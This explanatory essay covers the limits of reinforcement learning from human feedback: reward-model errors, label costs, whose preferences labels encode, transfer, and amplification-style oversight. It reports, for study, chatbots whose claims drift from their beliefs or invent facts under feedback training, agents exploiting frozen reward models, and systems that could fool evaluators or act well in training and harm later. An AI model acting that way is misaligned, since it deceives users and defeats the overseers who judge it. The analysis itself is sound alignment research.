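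The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions. Its claims had diverged from these estimates, so the problem wasn't mainly that its beliefs had become less accurate.

Simulated outcomes can help even when the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot can't improve them by making the product sound better. But this requires an outcome that someone can simulate. A simulator can look up in a table whether a television has 8K resolution, but no comparable simulator exists for the effects of an economic policy.

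Comparisons can also mislead a reward model when an outcome shows up in only some samples. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* gives the example of two actions, A, which is always visibly worth 1, and B, which labelers value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest because they overlook its benefit. Labelers choose A 60% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices scores A higher, although B is worth more on average. The reward model can miss rare harm in the same way, because an action that looks slightly better than its alternative in 99% of samples and disastrous in 1% wins 99% of its comparisons.

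### Harder tasks and the number of labels

The experiments used 700 labels for a simulated robot, 5,500 for an Atari game and about 65,000 for summaries. These counts don't isolate the effect of task difficulty, because the model, the learning algorithm and the supervision of labelers also changed. The robot experiments trained a small network with no pretraining, while the summary experiments started from a language model with billions of parameters. The 2019 style tasks used fewer labels than an Atari game, so they don't fit a simple curve of labels against difficulty.

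Stiennon and colleagues measured how a reward model's accuracy grew with the number of labels, but only for one task. To find out how the number of labels needed changes with difficulty, researchers would have to vary only the task, for example by using longer and longer documents, and keep the model, labelers and instructions the same. They would then measure how many labels each policy needs to reach the same standard.

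There is reason to expect that more complex tasks will need more labels. Leike and colleagues point out that the more complex a task is, the more details of the user's intentions an agent has to know. Labels have to supply those details unless pretraining does. But a larger pretrained model may already represent more of them, so the number of labels could stay flat or even fall as models improve.

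The time each label takes may become a bigger obstacle than the number of labels. Suppose a specialist needs a full working day to compare two research plans. Even if 5,000 comparisons were enough, one person working 250 days a year would need about 20 years to make them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* describes a milder version of this problem for chatbots. Long conversations take longer to judge, so developers with a fixed budget either collect fewer labels or leave out long conversations. Both choices tend to make training less effective for long conversations.

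### Whose standard the labels express

In the Atari benchmarks, the game's score determined which behavior was better. Stiennon and colleagues had no such score, so they defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". Because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves, they hired labelers and trained them to agree with the researchers. This was a sensible way to correct the 2019 mismatch between labelers' and researchers' judgments, but it meant the experiment tested only whether a policy can learn a standard that a small group has already agreed on.

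"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" says that deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward, but that researchers' labels probably shouldn't be the gold standard on questions where people disagree about the right behavior. It recommends including people from the affected groups in defining good behavior and hiring them as labelers. Leike and colleagues had set the issue aside by considering only a single agent serving a single user. They argued that the method would work with any user's preferences if people gave enough feedback.

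The Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement as random error. Suppose 60% of people always prefer brief answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones. A reward model fitted to their choices scores brief answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The difference would be the same if each person chose brief answers 60% of the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* notes that a mixture of different preferences generally can't be recovered from comparisons without additional information, such as who made each comparison.

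Policy training then increases the majority's advantage. In the optimal policy under a KL penalty, a score difference of 0.405 multiplies the odds of a brief answer by exp(0.405/β). If both kinds of answer were equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, brief answers become about 58 times as likely as detailed ones, so the 40% of people who want detail would get it less than 2% of the time.

The choice of labelers therefore matters even if each one is careful. According to the same survey, about half of the labelers on a 2022 OpenAI project were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI had again chosen labelers partly because they agreed with its researchers. Other studies found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though according to the survey the exact cause is unclear.

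Developers can recruit a wider range of people, model evaluators separately or adapt a system to each user. These measures can preserve disagreement that averaging would hide, but when a system has to behave the same way for everyone, someone still has to decide how much each group's view counts.

### Using a reward model on a new task

The four studies tested transfer directly only once, when the 2020 reward model, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, judged summaries of news articles. It predicted a labeler's preferences about as well as a second labeler did. Both tasks were English summarization, and labelers wanted much the same things in each, so the result is weak evidence about whether a reward model trained on summaries could judge a computer program or medical advice.

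A reward model can fail to transfer even if all its labels are correct, because many reward functions may fit the same comparisons. Suppose every preferred summary in the data is both accurate and confident. A reward model that rewards confidence would fit those comparisons as well as one that rewards accuracy, and researchers could tell which of the two they had trained only by testing it on new cases. The Atari agents that exploited frozen reward models showed that this kind of failure can happen within a single game.

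Later studies of a related question found that a policy's habits, including bad ones, carry over to new tasks. Liang and colleagues trained their shopping chatbots only on shopping conversations, then gave them a standard test of truthful question answering. Training on immediate feedback made the chatbots less truthful, while training on feedback given after the outcome made them more truthful. After Wei and colleagues trained their models on criminal trials, the models also invented more facts when selling a house or giving nutrition advice.

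If feedback on some tasks also changes behavior on others, a limited set of good labels could improve behavior well beyond the tasks that people judged. A mistake in the feedback for one task could also affect others that nobody was checking. Stiennon and colleagues suggested saving labels by training models to predict feedback on many tasks, but left this for future work.

### Helping people to judge

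Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone. People first train agents on tasks they can evaluate without help. Those agents then help them evaluate a harder task, the agent trained on that task helps with a still harder one, and so on. Someone assessing a long technical plan might, for example, have one assistant check the calculations and another summarize the objections.

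The 2018 paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describes a similar idea, iterated amplification, for answering questions:

1. A person receives a question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines their answers.
3. The model trains to give the combined answer directly.
4. The improved model helps with the next round of questions.

At first the model's answers are useless, and it can learn only from questions simple enough for the person to answer alone. Once the model has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. To keep human effort low, a second network learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and produces most of the training examples.

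Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model could learn hard tasks by splitting questions into easier ones. They used five artificial problems, such as applying a reordering of 64 items up to 64 times. A question about 64 applications can be split into two about 32 each, and those can be split again. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This suggests that a hard task might need relatively few human decisions if people can break it into parts.

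In the experiments, a hand-written program split all the problems into smaller ones. The researchers said the results gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems. Some judgments may also depend on seeing the whole. For example, a plan can be a bad idea even if every paragraph in it is sound.

Assistants help only if they notice what the person misses. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and an independent checker overlooks one error in ten, 1% of the answers are undetected errors, compared with 10% if the checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different language models are substantially correlated, and increasingly so as the models become more capable. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers didn't solve the problem, because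 errors in those readings were at least as correlated and harder to detect.

Combining people with models might avoid some of these shared errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) starts from the idea that the two make different kinds of mistakes, and tests a method that uses calibrated confidence to choose between the person's answer and the model's. Unaided people are often less accurate than the AI, so letting them make the final decision isn't enough.

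*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research themselves, their work will probably contain systematic errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch, and that the volume of work may pressure reviewers to rush. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but in the setting it describes, the judge, the assistant and the system under review could all share a blind spot.

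### Later defenses and criticisms

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano wrote that he had never expected the simple version of this method to be enough, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well in training but later cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was unworkable, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. He wanted a working version that would let researchers study those problems directly and serve as a component for more ambitious methods, such as amplification and recursive reward modeling, which also learn from expensive evaluations.

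The experiments met their aim of using few enough labels to make human feedback affordable, but they did not test whether a few human judgments can control a very capable system.

Some critics thought the work had done harm by making AI more profitable and speeding up its development. One commenter on the retrospective argued that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with end users and had made it much easier to try, and many people hadn't realized how good language models already were. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. He accepted the $10 billion figure once the commenter explained that it was part of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion.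 He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

The two sides had little evidence about how much RLHF itself contributed. Commenters compared two OpenAI models, one trained on the outputs people rated highest and a later one trained with PPO against a reward model. The later model seemed better, but it may also have had different pretraining data.

Another objection is that the method hides problems by training away only the bad behavior that human judges notice. Christiano agreed that this can happen, but answered that researchers can still study models trained without human feedback, or deliberately train a model with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results.

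*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations*, published the same year by Stephen Casper and colleagues, separates problems that better practice could solve from fundamental ones, which would take a different method. It treats careless mistakes and missing camera angles as solvable. The fundamental problems include tasks too difficult for people to judge, evaluators who can be misled, and representing a diverse society with one reward function. The survey concludes that relying heavily on RLHF is risky and recommends several safety measures whose weaknesses don't overlap.

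Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a different method. Christiano regarded AI assistance for human judges as an improvement to RLHF, because the system still learns from expensive evaluations. He thought such improvements had a good chance of working for systems modestly more capable than people. He found it very unclear whether the remaining problems would become fatal before or after AI could transform society.
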